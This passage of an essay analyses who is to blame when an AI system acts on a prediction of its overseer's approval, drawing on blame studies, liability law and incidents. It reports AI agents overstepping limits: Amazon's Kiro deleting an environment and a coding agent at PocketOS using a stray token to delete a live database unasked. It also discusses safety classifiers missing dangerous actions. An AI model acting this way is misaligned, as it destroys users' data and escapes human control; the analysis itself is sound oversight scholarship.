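Philosophers' intuitions about blame may differ from other people's. Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, tested whether people hold someone more responsible for an act he was forced to do if he also wanted to do it.

In their first experiment, 72 students each read one version of a story about Bill, who has found out that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers seize the plane carrying all three and order Bill to shoot Frank. In some versions, Bill has already decided to kill Frank and is glad of the chance. In others, he has forgiven Frank and is horrified as he shoots him. The pressure also varied, with either three nervous hijackers whom Bill might have resisted or eight who threatened to kill Frank, Bill and ten other passengers if he refused.

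Some philosophers objected that Bill could still have refused. For a second experiment, with 48 students, Woolfolk and colleagues therefore added a "compliance drug" that left Bill watching his own hand pull the trigger. Students rated how far they agreed that Bill was responsible for Frank's death, from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

| | Three hijackers | Eight hijackers | Compliance drug |
|---|---|---|---|
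| Bill wanted to kill Frank | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Bill did not want to | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

The figures for three and eight hijackers combine both experiments. In a third experiment, 48 other students gave Bill a rating of 6.44 when he bought a gun and shot Frank with nobody forcing him. They also confirmed that the drug left him with the least freedom.

Wanting the death raised Bill's rating by about a point or more at every level of pressure. People therefore don't judge only by what someone could have avoided. Only about eight students read each version in the second experiment, so the size of the gap under the drug is uncertain.

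The result supports the utility less than it might seem to. Even under the drug, Bill's finger pulled the trigger, while the engineer did nothing. The students also compared a man who wanted his friend dead with one who didn't. The careless engineer doesn't read her messages, but she doesn't want the clinic to lose its water. To learn how people would judge her, researchers would need a study that, unlike this one, varies what an overseer would have approved when a machine acts without her.

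### What the overseer did do

An overseer may have done plenty to deserve blame without anyone imagining an approval.

In the basic version of the example, the utility switched prediction on. Suppose instead that the engineer did. She controlled that choice, so her blame depends on what she knew or should have known about how the predictions fail. If she switched it on for every valve without checking which ones supplied a clinic, she risked other people's safety. She did much less if the feature came on by default and she dismissed a single notice.

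An overseer who lets the system act when it is 95% confident she would approve accepts that it may sometimes do what she would have refused. That could be sensible for small pressure adjustments, but using the same threshold for a valve that supplies dialysis machines is careless, however likely she was to have approved the action that night.

The engineer was at fault each time she approved a request without reading it, because she might have let something dangerous through. Whether she is also to blame for what a predictor learned from those approvals depends on whether she knew, or should have known, that they would train one, and on how much they contributed. If the developer pooled the records of thousands of engineers, hers may have made no difference. A utility that sent her hundreds of trivial requests a week helped create her habit of approving them unread.

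*Failing to review.* If her job included checking a weekly list of valves the AI had closed because it predicted she would approve, and she skipped it, she may have missed an earlier closure that cut off a customer. Skipping the list adds little to her blame if it showed only valve numbers, or if tonight's closure was the first of its kind.

Luck returns here in a more familiar form. If two engineers configure their systems with equal carelessness and a patient is harmed at only one utility, Zimmerman would say that they are equally blameworthy, but that one is also responsible for an injury. Hartman defends the opposite view in *Accepting Moral Luck*, arguing that a reckless driver who kills a pedestrian deserves more blame than an equally reckless driver who doesn't. Either way, the engineer's own choice contributed to the harm, so nobody has to ask what she would have said.

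We can test this with the four cases, because they differ in what she would have said. Suppose that in each case she had switched on prediction for every valve, at 95%, without checking what the valves supplied.

- *Correct prediction.* Closing the valve was the right decision, and she would have made it. She was still careless to hand over every valve unchecked. This time the carelessness happened to lead to a decision she could defend.
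- *Wrong prediction.* She can truthfully say that she would have refused. That is no excuse, because she set the system to act without giving her the chance to refuse.
- *No answer to predict.* There may be no fact about what she would have said. There is a fact about which settings she chose.
- *Careless approval predicted.* Her unread approvals are a further fault, but she committed it on earlier nights. Her fault would be the same if a request tonight would, for once, have caught her attention.

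Now suppose that the utility switched on a predictor without telling her, that she had no duty to review its actions, and that she had read every request she ever received. If the predictor, trained on other engineers' clicks, closes the valve in her name, she has done nothing wrong, whether she would have approved the closure, refused it or not known what to say.

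## The overseer as a moral crumple zone

An engineer who did nothing wrong may still get the blame when a system closes a valve in her name. People can find out who was on duty long before they find out how the software works. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that blaming the nearest human operator protects the automated system, because people go on thinking that the technology worked and the person failed. She writes about how journalists, officials and the public see accidents and leaves legal liability aside, though she expects those views to influence it.

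### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to fix a clogged pipe when they accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's main cooling circuit. The automatic system shut the reactor down, as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure but jammed open, and cooling water drained out. A backup supply also failed because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

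The automatic system received the water level in the steam generators directly, but the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

The operators controlled the pumps, and their decision made the accident much worse. The machine controlled the shutdown and the relief valve, and its designers had determined what the operators could see. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running, and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

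Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but also said that the accident would have been a minor incident without "human failures". Elish points out that "human error" in such reports usually means error by the operator, not by the people who designed the system.

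Operators don't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a software fault made the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, indicate that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave patients several doses. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and because the story came out almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the problem to the manufacturer. The sleeping engineer knew as little as the technicians did, but the utility's managers will read the log the next morning, before a similar investigation could be completed.

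### When the operator pressed nothing

The operators at Three Mile Island did switch off the pumps themselves. In 2015, Tesla proposed that a self-driving car should change lanes only after the driver approved with the turn signal, which would also have given the driver some part in the decision. A system that acts on predicted approval gives the driver or engineer no part in the decision, but it may still leave a record that they took part.

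A log entry such as "approved by duty engineer (predicted, 97%)" is already misleading, and it becomes false if a manager's summary leaves out the part in brackets. Software that stores engineers' actual clicks and predicted approvals in the same "approved" field makes that mistake easy.

The engineer may also be more exposed to blame than an ordinary operator because the developer may have a record of every request she approved, when she approved it and how long she took. If she approved forty closures within two seconds each, the utility can say that the system only did what she always does. That could easily persuade a journalist or a disciplinary panel, even though it doesn't show that she decided anything that night. If she says that she would have refused this one, her only evidence is her word, while the developer can cite a percentage for how likely she was to approve it.

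How the developer defines success can make this worse. Elish describes a similar problem with autopilots. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Likewise, if a predictor's job is to match what the engineer would press, then a predictor that closes the valve because she would have tapped "approve" has done its job, and any fault must be hers.

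However, the overseer can truthfully say that nobody asked her. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such defence, and it is easy to check whether the system sent her a request. This defence is stronger than an excuse because she denies that the decision was hers. Anyone who accepts it will want to know who decided that the system needn't ask her.

Whether her defence succeeds depends partly on the utility's choices, such as how the log records predictions, who can see her past approvals and who speaks to the press first. Her defence is much weaker if she enabled the prediction feature herself, because the utility can then reply that she told the system not to ask her.

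### "User error" at Amazon

Amazon gave a similar reply in a dispute over an outage in December 2025. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* summarises the original reporting. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division, had let its coding agent Kiro change a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

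Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson added, in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise.

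Amazon may be right about the access controls, since a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. But the permissions explain only why Kiro was able to delete it, and the dispute began because Kiro selected deletion as the way to fix a problem. The term "user error" is also a little odd, because it blames the engineers, the only people involved who were neither developer nor deployer. Amazon was both, since it built the tool, ran the system and employed the engineers.

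Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the engineers' mistake wasn't the whole cause. According to The Decoder, the AI tools had previously had the same permissions as human operators, without that review. Amazon says it adds safeguards after any incident, however small, so the change isn't an admission. Still, adding a second reviewer would be an odd remedy if the only problem was that one person had set a role incorrectly.

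In March 2026, Amazon disputed another report, about outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that AI hadn't caused it, and that the company's own systems had let a mistake by engineers spread further than it should have. Amazon still traced the incident to a human mistake, but it assigned some responsibility to its systems. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss them.

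The engineers may not have been entirely free to avoid the tool, either. Huang (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a few weeks before the December outage, Amazon had set a target for engineers to use its AI coding tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. An employer that requires its staff to delegate work to a tool bears some responsibility for that work.

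Nobody has reported that Kiro predicted anyone's approval. It acted on permissions that people had set, so Amazon could point to a user's mistake. If Kiro had skipped the question because it expected the engineer to say yes, Amazon would have had to point to whoever had turned on the feature that let it skip the question. In the valve example, that was the utility. If the utility still wanted to blame the engineer, it could cite only her past approvals or her failure to notice the problem afterwards.

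### Whether she should have caught it

The utility might say that the engineer's job included reviewing what the system had done. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe how demanding such review is. They spent time in a computational biology lab where scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The lab's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. One agent produced a tidy file with figures inside the permitted margin, so it would have passed an automatic check. The scientists went through its steps and found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average.

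A predictor of the engineer's approvals could be right for equally bad reasons. Suppose it has learned that she approves closures at night, nearly all of which have been harmless. It will match her decisions for months, and a reviewer who checks only the outcomes will find nothing wrong until a clinic opens late.

Checking the steps takes far longer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. An engineer who had to read that much about every valve would have no time to run the network.

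Passi and Singh conclude that people can oversee an agent only if they know what it can and can't do, can see what it is doing, can control it and can step in before the damage is done. They argue that users who lack these become moral crumple zones. When the agent acts on predicted approval, the engineer can't step in before the valve closes unless she happens to be watching. If nobody has told her the feature is on, she lacks the other three as well. But Passi and Singh studied how hard oversight is, and didn't measure whom people blame when it fails.

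### Whom people blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with people in Britain and the United States. In the first, 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. They rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user an average of 45.

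The second experiment varied how much the user had decided, with just over 50 people reading each version. The average blame ratings were:

| What the user decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking banks | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| To make money, by unspecified means | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither the goal nor the means | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The user's blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method, which suggests the engineer would be blamed less too. But it didn't fall further when the AI also chose the goal. Participants still gave about half the maximum blame to a user who had decided nothing relevant. Some may have picked the middle of the scale because they were unsure, and this user had at least been talking to the AI. Even so, the result suggests that an overseer who decided nothing may still be blamed.

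In the third experiment, the human and the AI swapped roles. The AI told a person to make money, and the person independently decided to hack banks. The person received a blame rating of about 94, compared with about 74 for the AI when it had made the same decision. If people judge a decision more harshly when a human makes it, then recording the system's decision as the engineer's moves the blame to her and may also increase it.

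Participants blamed the user less when they were told more about the other contributors to the harm. In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its safety tests, and ratings of the user fell while those of the AI barely changed. In the fifth, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's blame rating was 28, compared with 50 in a different group that had read about a single AI system. An account of the valve closure that mentions the predictor, its developer and the utility's settings should therefore reduce the blame placed on the engineer, though early reports may mention none of them.

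*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) provides the best evidence that she would be less exposed to blame. The study compared harms caused by human drivers and soldiers with identical harms caused by autonomous cars and robot soldiers. Participants blamed the human less, and the manufacturer and its executives more, when the human was less involved or didn't know about the programming that led to the harm. This held whether participants rated each party separately or divided up a fixed amount of blame. An engineer who doesn't know that the utility has turned prediction on is in much the same position.

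The engineer's record could still count against her. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study of almost 5,000 people, who blamed the human driver more than the car when both had made mistakes. *Who's to Blame*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine acted independently, and blame depended on who had broken a norm, not on whether the agent was human or machine. In both sets of studies, it mattered whether the human had done something wrong. Unlike a careful engineer, a careless one has a record of a hundred approvals she gave without reading the requests, and people may treat them as her mistake on the night of the leak even though she gave them earlier.

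People also blame the machine itself. In the PNAS opinion article *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that institutions should treat such blame as a clue to what went wrong. The article presents no new data but draws on McManus and colleagues and on Killoran's earlier thesis, *Blame Ascriptions Toward Autonomous Agents* (2025). For the thesis, Killoran interviewed 34 people and ran an experiment with fictional cases, in which participants blamed an AI system more if it seemed autonomous or hard to understand.

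Killoran and Park sort complaints about AI into three types: people say that they don't understand the system, that it took a decision away from them, or that it did something morally unacceptable. "It never asked me" is a complaint of the second type, about losing control. Killoran and Park think such complaints show that a system's design has moved authority away from people who should have it. If they are right, the utility should respond to the engineer's protest by examining its own settings, even if it suspects that she is only defending herself.

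### The experiment nobody has run

Participants in these studies judged people who gave instructions, drove, fought or handed their work to a machine, but never someone whose approval a machine had predicted. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) comes close to testing this. In that study, 300 adults each read one of three versions of a legal decision made with AI. But the versions differed in the AI's function, the human's authority and the human's chances to intervene all at once, so the design can't isolate the effect of not asking someone.

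A better experiment would use two versions of the valve story in which the engineer is asleep and does nothing. In one, the system closes the valve because it judges that doing so is safe. In the other, it closes the valve because it predicts that she would approve. Half the readers of each version would be told that she always reads approval requests, and the other half would be told that she usually approves them without reading them.

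If readers blame the careless engineer equally in both versions, they are blaming her for her habits. If they blame her more when the system relied on a prediction, they are treating the prediction as something she did. Two more versions, one where she approves a request after reading it and one where she approves it without reading it, would show how close readers come to treating a predicted approval as a real one.

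Participants should rate the engineer, the utility, the developer and the system separately, and say who should explain the closure and who should pay. Some versions could add that the engineer would have refused, or that nobody can know what she would have said.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\Delta$ points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

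$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

people in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, $\sigma$ was about 35 for the user's blame. Detecting a difference of 10 points would then take about 190 people per group, more than twice as many as in any of their groups. Testing whether carelessness adds 10 points *more* blame under prediction than under a safety judgment would take about twice as many again, because that compares two differences.

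Participants could also rate everyone's blame twice, because Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after an accident, when little is known. They would give the first rating after seeing only the log, which would read "approved by duty engineer" for half of them and "approval predicted; engineer not asked" for the other half. They would give the second after reading the full story. If those who first read "approved" still blamed the engineer more at the end, correcting the record afterwards would not be enough to protect her, and the utility would need to log predictions accurately from the start.

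## What the developer of the predictor answers for

The developer designed the software, which limits what the utility can log. The developer also decided what the predictor estimates, how confident it must be to act without asking, which actions it must always ask about, whether prediction is on by default, and what overseers learn about its errors. The developer made these decisions before the engineer came on duty, and they affect how often each of the four cases occurs.

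A developer is negligent if it doesn't take reasonable care. California's general rule, restated in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". It is less clear what ordinary care requires of a company whose software predicts whether a person would approve an action.

### The developer's choices

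If the developer trains the predictor on an overseer's clicks, the system will often act on careless approvals. Training it to predict her considered judgment instead will make this less common, but the system will then rely more on answers that may not exist, such as how she would weigh a clinic against a substation. Clicks may be good enough for sorting alerts, but using them to authorise actions that can injure people is negligent if the developer knows how carelessly people click. Any developer of such software ought to know this, since Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of clearly dangerous commands. At the least, the developer should discard approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the request.

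The confidence threshold mainly affects how often the system acts on a wrong prediction. Suppose a question costs $c$ in time and delay, and an action the engineer would have refused costs $L$ on average. If the probability that she would approve is $p$, acting without asking has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. The system should therefore act alone only if this is less than $c$, which means only if

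$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a question costs 5 dollars and a wrong pressure adjustment costs 100, the system should act without asking only when it is at least 95% confident that the engineer would approve. If a wrongly closed valve costs 500,000 dollars, the threshold rises to 99.999%. No predictor trained on a few hundred clicks could justify that much confidence, so the system should ask. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test for negligence in 1947, under which it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. A developer that sets the same threshold for pressure adjustments and clinic valves would probably fail this test. But no threshold protects anyone from the habits of a careless engineer who approves nearly everything, because the system would be right to be confident that she would approve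 a harmful action too.

A list of actions the AI must always ask about is most useful when the overseer has no judgment to predict, because a predictor may be confident about a situation the overseer has never faced. It also prevents some wrong predictions. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, describes an investor, Jason Yeh, who asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee he never approved. Vogel, who runs the AI governance organisation EqualAI, wants safeguards before an assistant spends money, changes who can access an account or shares sensitive data.

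For a water network, the equivalent list would include any closure that could cut off people who depend on the supply to stay alive. The developer can't be expected to know about a particular clinic, but it can foresee that every town has such customers, and it could require the utility to mark them on the map before the predictor will run. Leaving these closures off the list and giving the utility no way to add them would be negligent.

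Turning prediction on by default means more overseers get predicted approvals without having thought about it. This makes all four cases more common, since each requires a system that acts without requesting approval. The careless cases probably increase most, because people who click through approval requests are also likely to click through a notice about a new feature. Prediction by default is defensible for file edits that a programmer can undo, particularly if the software catches more danger than the programmer would. It is hard to defend where a mistake could injure someone, and harder still if nobody tells the engineer that the system no longer requests her approval.

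Knowing the predictor's error rates lets the utility keep it away from the valves where wrong predictions would do the most damage. A developer that advertises 97% agreement with users but doesn't disclose how many dangerous actions the predictor lets through has withheld the number the utility needs. The developer should also report the sample size and break the rate down by type of action, since an average over mostly routine work could hide very poor results on valves.

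### Seventeen a month

Suppose a system attempts 100 dangerous actions a month. If its predictor misses 17% of them, as Claude Code's classifier did in Anthropic's sample of real cases, 17 get through each month, or 204 a year.

The developer can be practically certain that some dangerous actions will get through. If the misses are independent, their number has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.17 \times 0.83} \approx 3.8$, so most months will have between 10 and 24, and the probability of a month with none is $0.83^{100}$, less than one in 100 million. But the developer can't predict which dangerous actions will be missed. If the system also wrongly stops 40 safe actions, it carries out 9,877, of which only about one in 580 is dangerous, so the developer could sincerely say of any single action that it expected no harm.

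Not knowing which predictions would be wrong is a weak excuse for a developer that knew some would be. A company that knows 17 of the ladders it sold this month have a cracked rung can't defend itself by saying it didn't know the one that broke was among them. Blame usually requires some awareness of what one's conduct might lead to, but it doesn't require knowing who will be hurt or when.

Buchak's objection to blaming people on the basis of statistics doesn't help the developer either. She objects to using a statistic to conclude that someone did something, but we know without one that the developer released the predictor. The statistic in this case is the miss rate, which the developer knew at the time.

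Still, foreseeing a rate can't be enough for blame. A hospital that gives penicillin to enough patients can be sure that some will have a bad reaction, but it does nothing wrong if it checks for allergies and the drug is worth the remaining risk. Similarly, the developer is to blame for the 17 only if it could reasonably have prevented some of them, or if the system wasn't worth using at all.

If a tired engineer approved dangerous actions as often as Anthropic's testers did, she would let through 86 of the 100, and replacing her with the predictor would prevent 69 of those a month. The developer could reasonably offer this as a defence to a utility that had been relying on engineers who approved actions without reading them. The defence is weaker if the developer could easily have improved the predictor.

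For example, suppose that 200 of the 10,000 actions affect customers who can't do without water, and that these include 60 of the 100 dangerous actions. The developer could make the system ask the engineer before taking any of these 200 actions that it would otherwise take without asking, which adds at most seven requests a day. About 10 of the 17 misses would then reach her. If she reads the requests and refuses eight out of ten dangerous ones, about 9 dangerous actions a month get through instead of 17. If she refuses as rarely as the testers did, about 16 get through.

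So a developer that could have achieved the larger reduction by asking the engineer seven questions a day, but didn't, is to blame for taking an unnecessary risk. But the questions work only if the engineer has time to read them, and the utility controls that.

It is also risky to put too much weight on what the developer knew. If measuring the miss rate makes a developer blameworthy, the safest policy is never to measure it, and Anthropic would be worse off for having published its 17% than a competitor that ran no tests. Negligence therefore has to include failing to find out the miss rate, as well as measuring only how well the predictor matches users' clicks.

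### "You accepted the risk"

The developer might reply that it disclosed the 17%, and that whoever turned prediction on accepted it. This is a good reply to a programmer who read the figure, decided the time saved was worth the risk, and lost a day of their own work. People may take risks with their own property, and a developer that tells them the odds has treated them fairly.

It is a poor answer to the dialysis patient, who never saw the figure and did not benefit from the time saved. The utility could accept the risk of a repair bill for itself, but it could not accept the risk of injury on the patient's behalf. The engineer accepted no risk either, unless she turned the feature on.

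Even the utility may not have accepted the risk it faced. A 17% average is a poor guide to valve closures, which are more like the actions in AmPermBench. The classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions it reviewed there. If the developer knew that its figure came from easier cases, it sold the predictor without disclosing the risk the utility would face.

A warning, such as Anthropic's advice to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, is useful to a customer who can follow it. To do so, the utility must know which closures are high-stakes, and the software must let it exempt them from prediction. If both are true, a utility that ignored the warning takes on a good part of the fault. If the developer could easily have made the system ask about those closures, the warning is not a substitute for doing so, because the developer could foresee that some customers wouldn't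 read it.

Developers may also use contracts to shift the cost. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which warns that contracts between vendors and businesses don't bind consumers or regulators. The firm adds that courts may scrutinise a disclaimer from a party that designed or controlled the agent in practice. The utility could promise to cover the developer's losses, but the patient could still sue the developer.

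### The deployer's share

The utility chose to use the predictor on this network. It decided which valves to include, whether to give the system the clinic's location and hours, how many requests the engineer had to handle, and whether to tell her that the system might act without asking her. A sensible way to divide the fault is by what each company could have known and changed. The utility could have known about the clinic, and the developer could have known that its predictor was overconfident about unfamiliar situations. Neither could easily have found out what the other knew without being told.

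On that basis, the utility is more at fault if it left the clinic off the map, and the developer is more at fault if the map was complete but the predictor never used it. If the system acted on a careless approval, the developer is at fault for training on approvals given without reading the requests, and the utility is at fault if it overloaded the engineer with requests. These faults are separate, so one company's carelessness doesn't reduce the other's.

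A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, with shares based on how much each contributed to the harm. If a court put the utility's share at 60% and the developer's at 40%, the patient could collect the full amount from either company without waiting for them to agree. The company that paid would then have to recover the other's share. The bill would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. It lists human control mechanisms among the factors for deciding whether a model is defective, and a patient's lawyer would have an obvious reason to challenge a mechanism that consults only a forecast of the human.

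The AI LEAD Act, a proposal in Congress, would protect patients differently. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a deployer might be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the developer's share. A utility that buys a predictor from a small foreign company would take on a good deal of risk under this rule.

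Companies often haven't settled any of this in advance. Vogel reports that when EqualAI ran a simulated crisis with executives who develop and deploy agents, the mock company's vendor contracts didn't specify who answers for an agent's mistakes, and its records weren't detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent had done.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A real incident in April 2026 involved more companies than the valve example does. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a coding agent ran into a credential problem while working in the staging (testing) environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent guessed at a fix and acted on it without asking anyone. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which took about nine seconds. The volume held the live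 database, and the backups were close enough to be lost too.

Each company could blame another. PocketOS, the deployer, had given the agent explicit safety rules, so it could blame the agent's developers for software that broke them. Cursor made the agent and Anthropic made the Claude model it ran on, so either could try to blame the other. Both could say that PocketOS had left a token where the agent would find it, and that the token could delete live data. The cloud provider could say that the token was valid, but its platform had carried out an irreversible deletion without requiring a second confirmation. These points can all be true, and each company could have made the loss less likely.

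Most headlines blamed an AI that had gone rogue, and the agent itself wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated. Brinsa, a consultant whose account includes no statements from the companies, argues that the token mattered more because it determined how much damage the agent could do, while the rules specified what it ought not to do.

Nobody has reported that the agent predicted anyone's approval, but the incident suggests how such a prediction could fail. Suppose a predictor had estimated whether PocketOS's founder would approve "deleting a volume in the test environment to fix a login problem". It might well have predicted yes, though it would surely have predicted no for "deleting the live database and its backups". A predictor forecasts an answer to a description of the action, so even a perfect model of the founder won't help if the agent has misunderstood what it is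 deleting. The founder, if consulted, could have asked what was on the volume. A developer that replaces consulting the person with a prediction therefore also has to make sure that something checks the description.

### The law in December 2026

In the European Union, the developer's liability may soon depend less on whether it was careless. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the product liability rules from 1985 and extends liability to software. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was negligent. According to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024), a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the directive, treats software developers as manufacturers.

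The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. A predictor that the utility installed in the autumn would therefore fall under the old rules, which didn't mention software.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. This test doesn't depend on how well the predictor matches the engineer. A system that correctly predicts a careless approval and cuts off a dialysis clinic could be defective even though it worked as the developer specified. If closing the valve was the right decision, a patient would find it harder to show a defect, because even a very safe system would have closed it.

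A 17% miss rate doesn't by itself determine whether the developer is liable. The patient wouldn't have to prove that the developer foresaw the rate or was to blame for it, but a court would still have to decide whether people are entitled to expect a lower one. The developer would owe the patient just as much if the utility had contributed to the harm, though it might recover money from the utility afterwards. The utility would usually be liable under national negligence law.

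Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Neither the developer nor the utility could defend itself by saying that the predictor closed the valve on its own. But the section doesn't create a new kind of liability, so the patient would still have to prove negligence or some other wrong.

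The section also leaves other defences open, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a developer could argue that asking would have made no difference because the engineer would have approved. Whether this works depends on what the patient says the developer did wrong. If the complaint is only that the system failed to ask, a careless engineer's likely approval is a serious obstacle. If the complaint is that the developer trained the system on unread clicks or let it ignore the map, her likely approval is irrelevant, since a well-designed system would have left the valve open or warned the clinic. Lawyers for the patient should choose the second complaint. They should also be wary of the developer's evidence of what she would have said, because it comes from the same predictor that closed the valve.

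The draft SAFE AI Act would go further and apply across the United States. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Whether it covered an action based on a predicted approval would depend largely on whose intention counts. The utility and the engineer didn't intend to cut off a clinic, but the developer did intend the system to close valves whenever it expected approval. If a developer could describe every such closure as intended, the rule would not cover the cases it seems designed for.

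Other proposals would help injured third parties in narrower ways. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for them to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Vogel describes the bill as covering agents that recklessly cause damage. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so a developer's measurements of its predictor's miss rate could become evidence against the developer.

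The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt whether existing US law covers rogue agents. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws extend poorly to agents. One problem is that the main federal hacking law requires a person to access a computer intentionally. A developer that sets a confidence threshold intends a policy, but perhaps not any particular intrusion.

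In March 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into its users' Amazon accounts, even though the users had asked it to, PYMNTS reports. Amazon hadn't authorised the access, and the users couldn't authorise it on Amazon's behalf. The case went to appeal, but if the ruling stands, a prediction that a user would approve probably couldn't authorise more than the user's actual permission did.

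Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, thinks existing law should come first. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that people don't treat a tool as the problem when it carries out a person's instruction. He had also suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in security tests hack someone, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency has since begun investigating the leading developers.

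Ferguson's comparison fits a given judgment better than a predicted one. If the engineer orders the system to close the valve, she has told the tool what to do. If the system acts on a prediction of her approval, nobody has told it to close this valve, but the utility has used a feature the developer built to have it close valves whenever it predicts that she would agree. Ferguson's reasoning would therefore assign responsibility to the utility and the developer rather than the engineer.

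He hasn't proposed that developers answer for everything their products do. In 2024, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. According to Brinsa, he thought a provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to break the law. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. By those standards, a developer whose assistant acts on predictions would more likely be liable for promising that it "never acts without your approval" than for selling a predictor that sometimes errs.

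Ferguson's remarks state how he would like to enforce the law, and no court has adopted them. In the most practical part, on evidence, he said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, infers that companies will need logs of who authorised each task, what permissions they granted and what limits applied. For the valve, the developer would have to make the software record that it had predicted the approval, what confidence it had assigned to the prediction, and who had set the threshold.

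## Whether anyone is left unaccountable, and whether the system can be blamed

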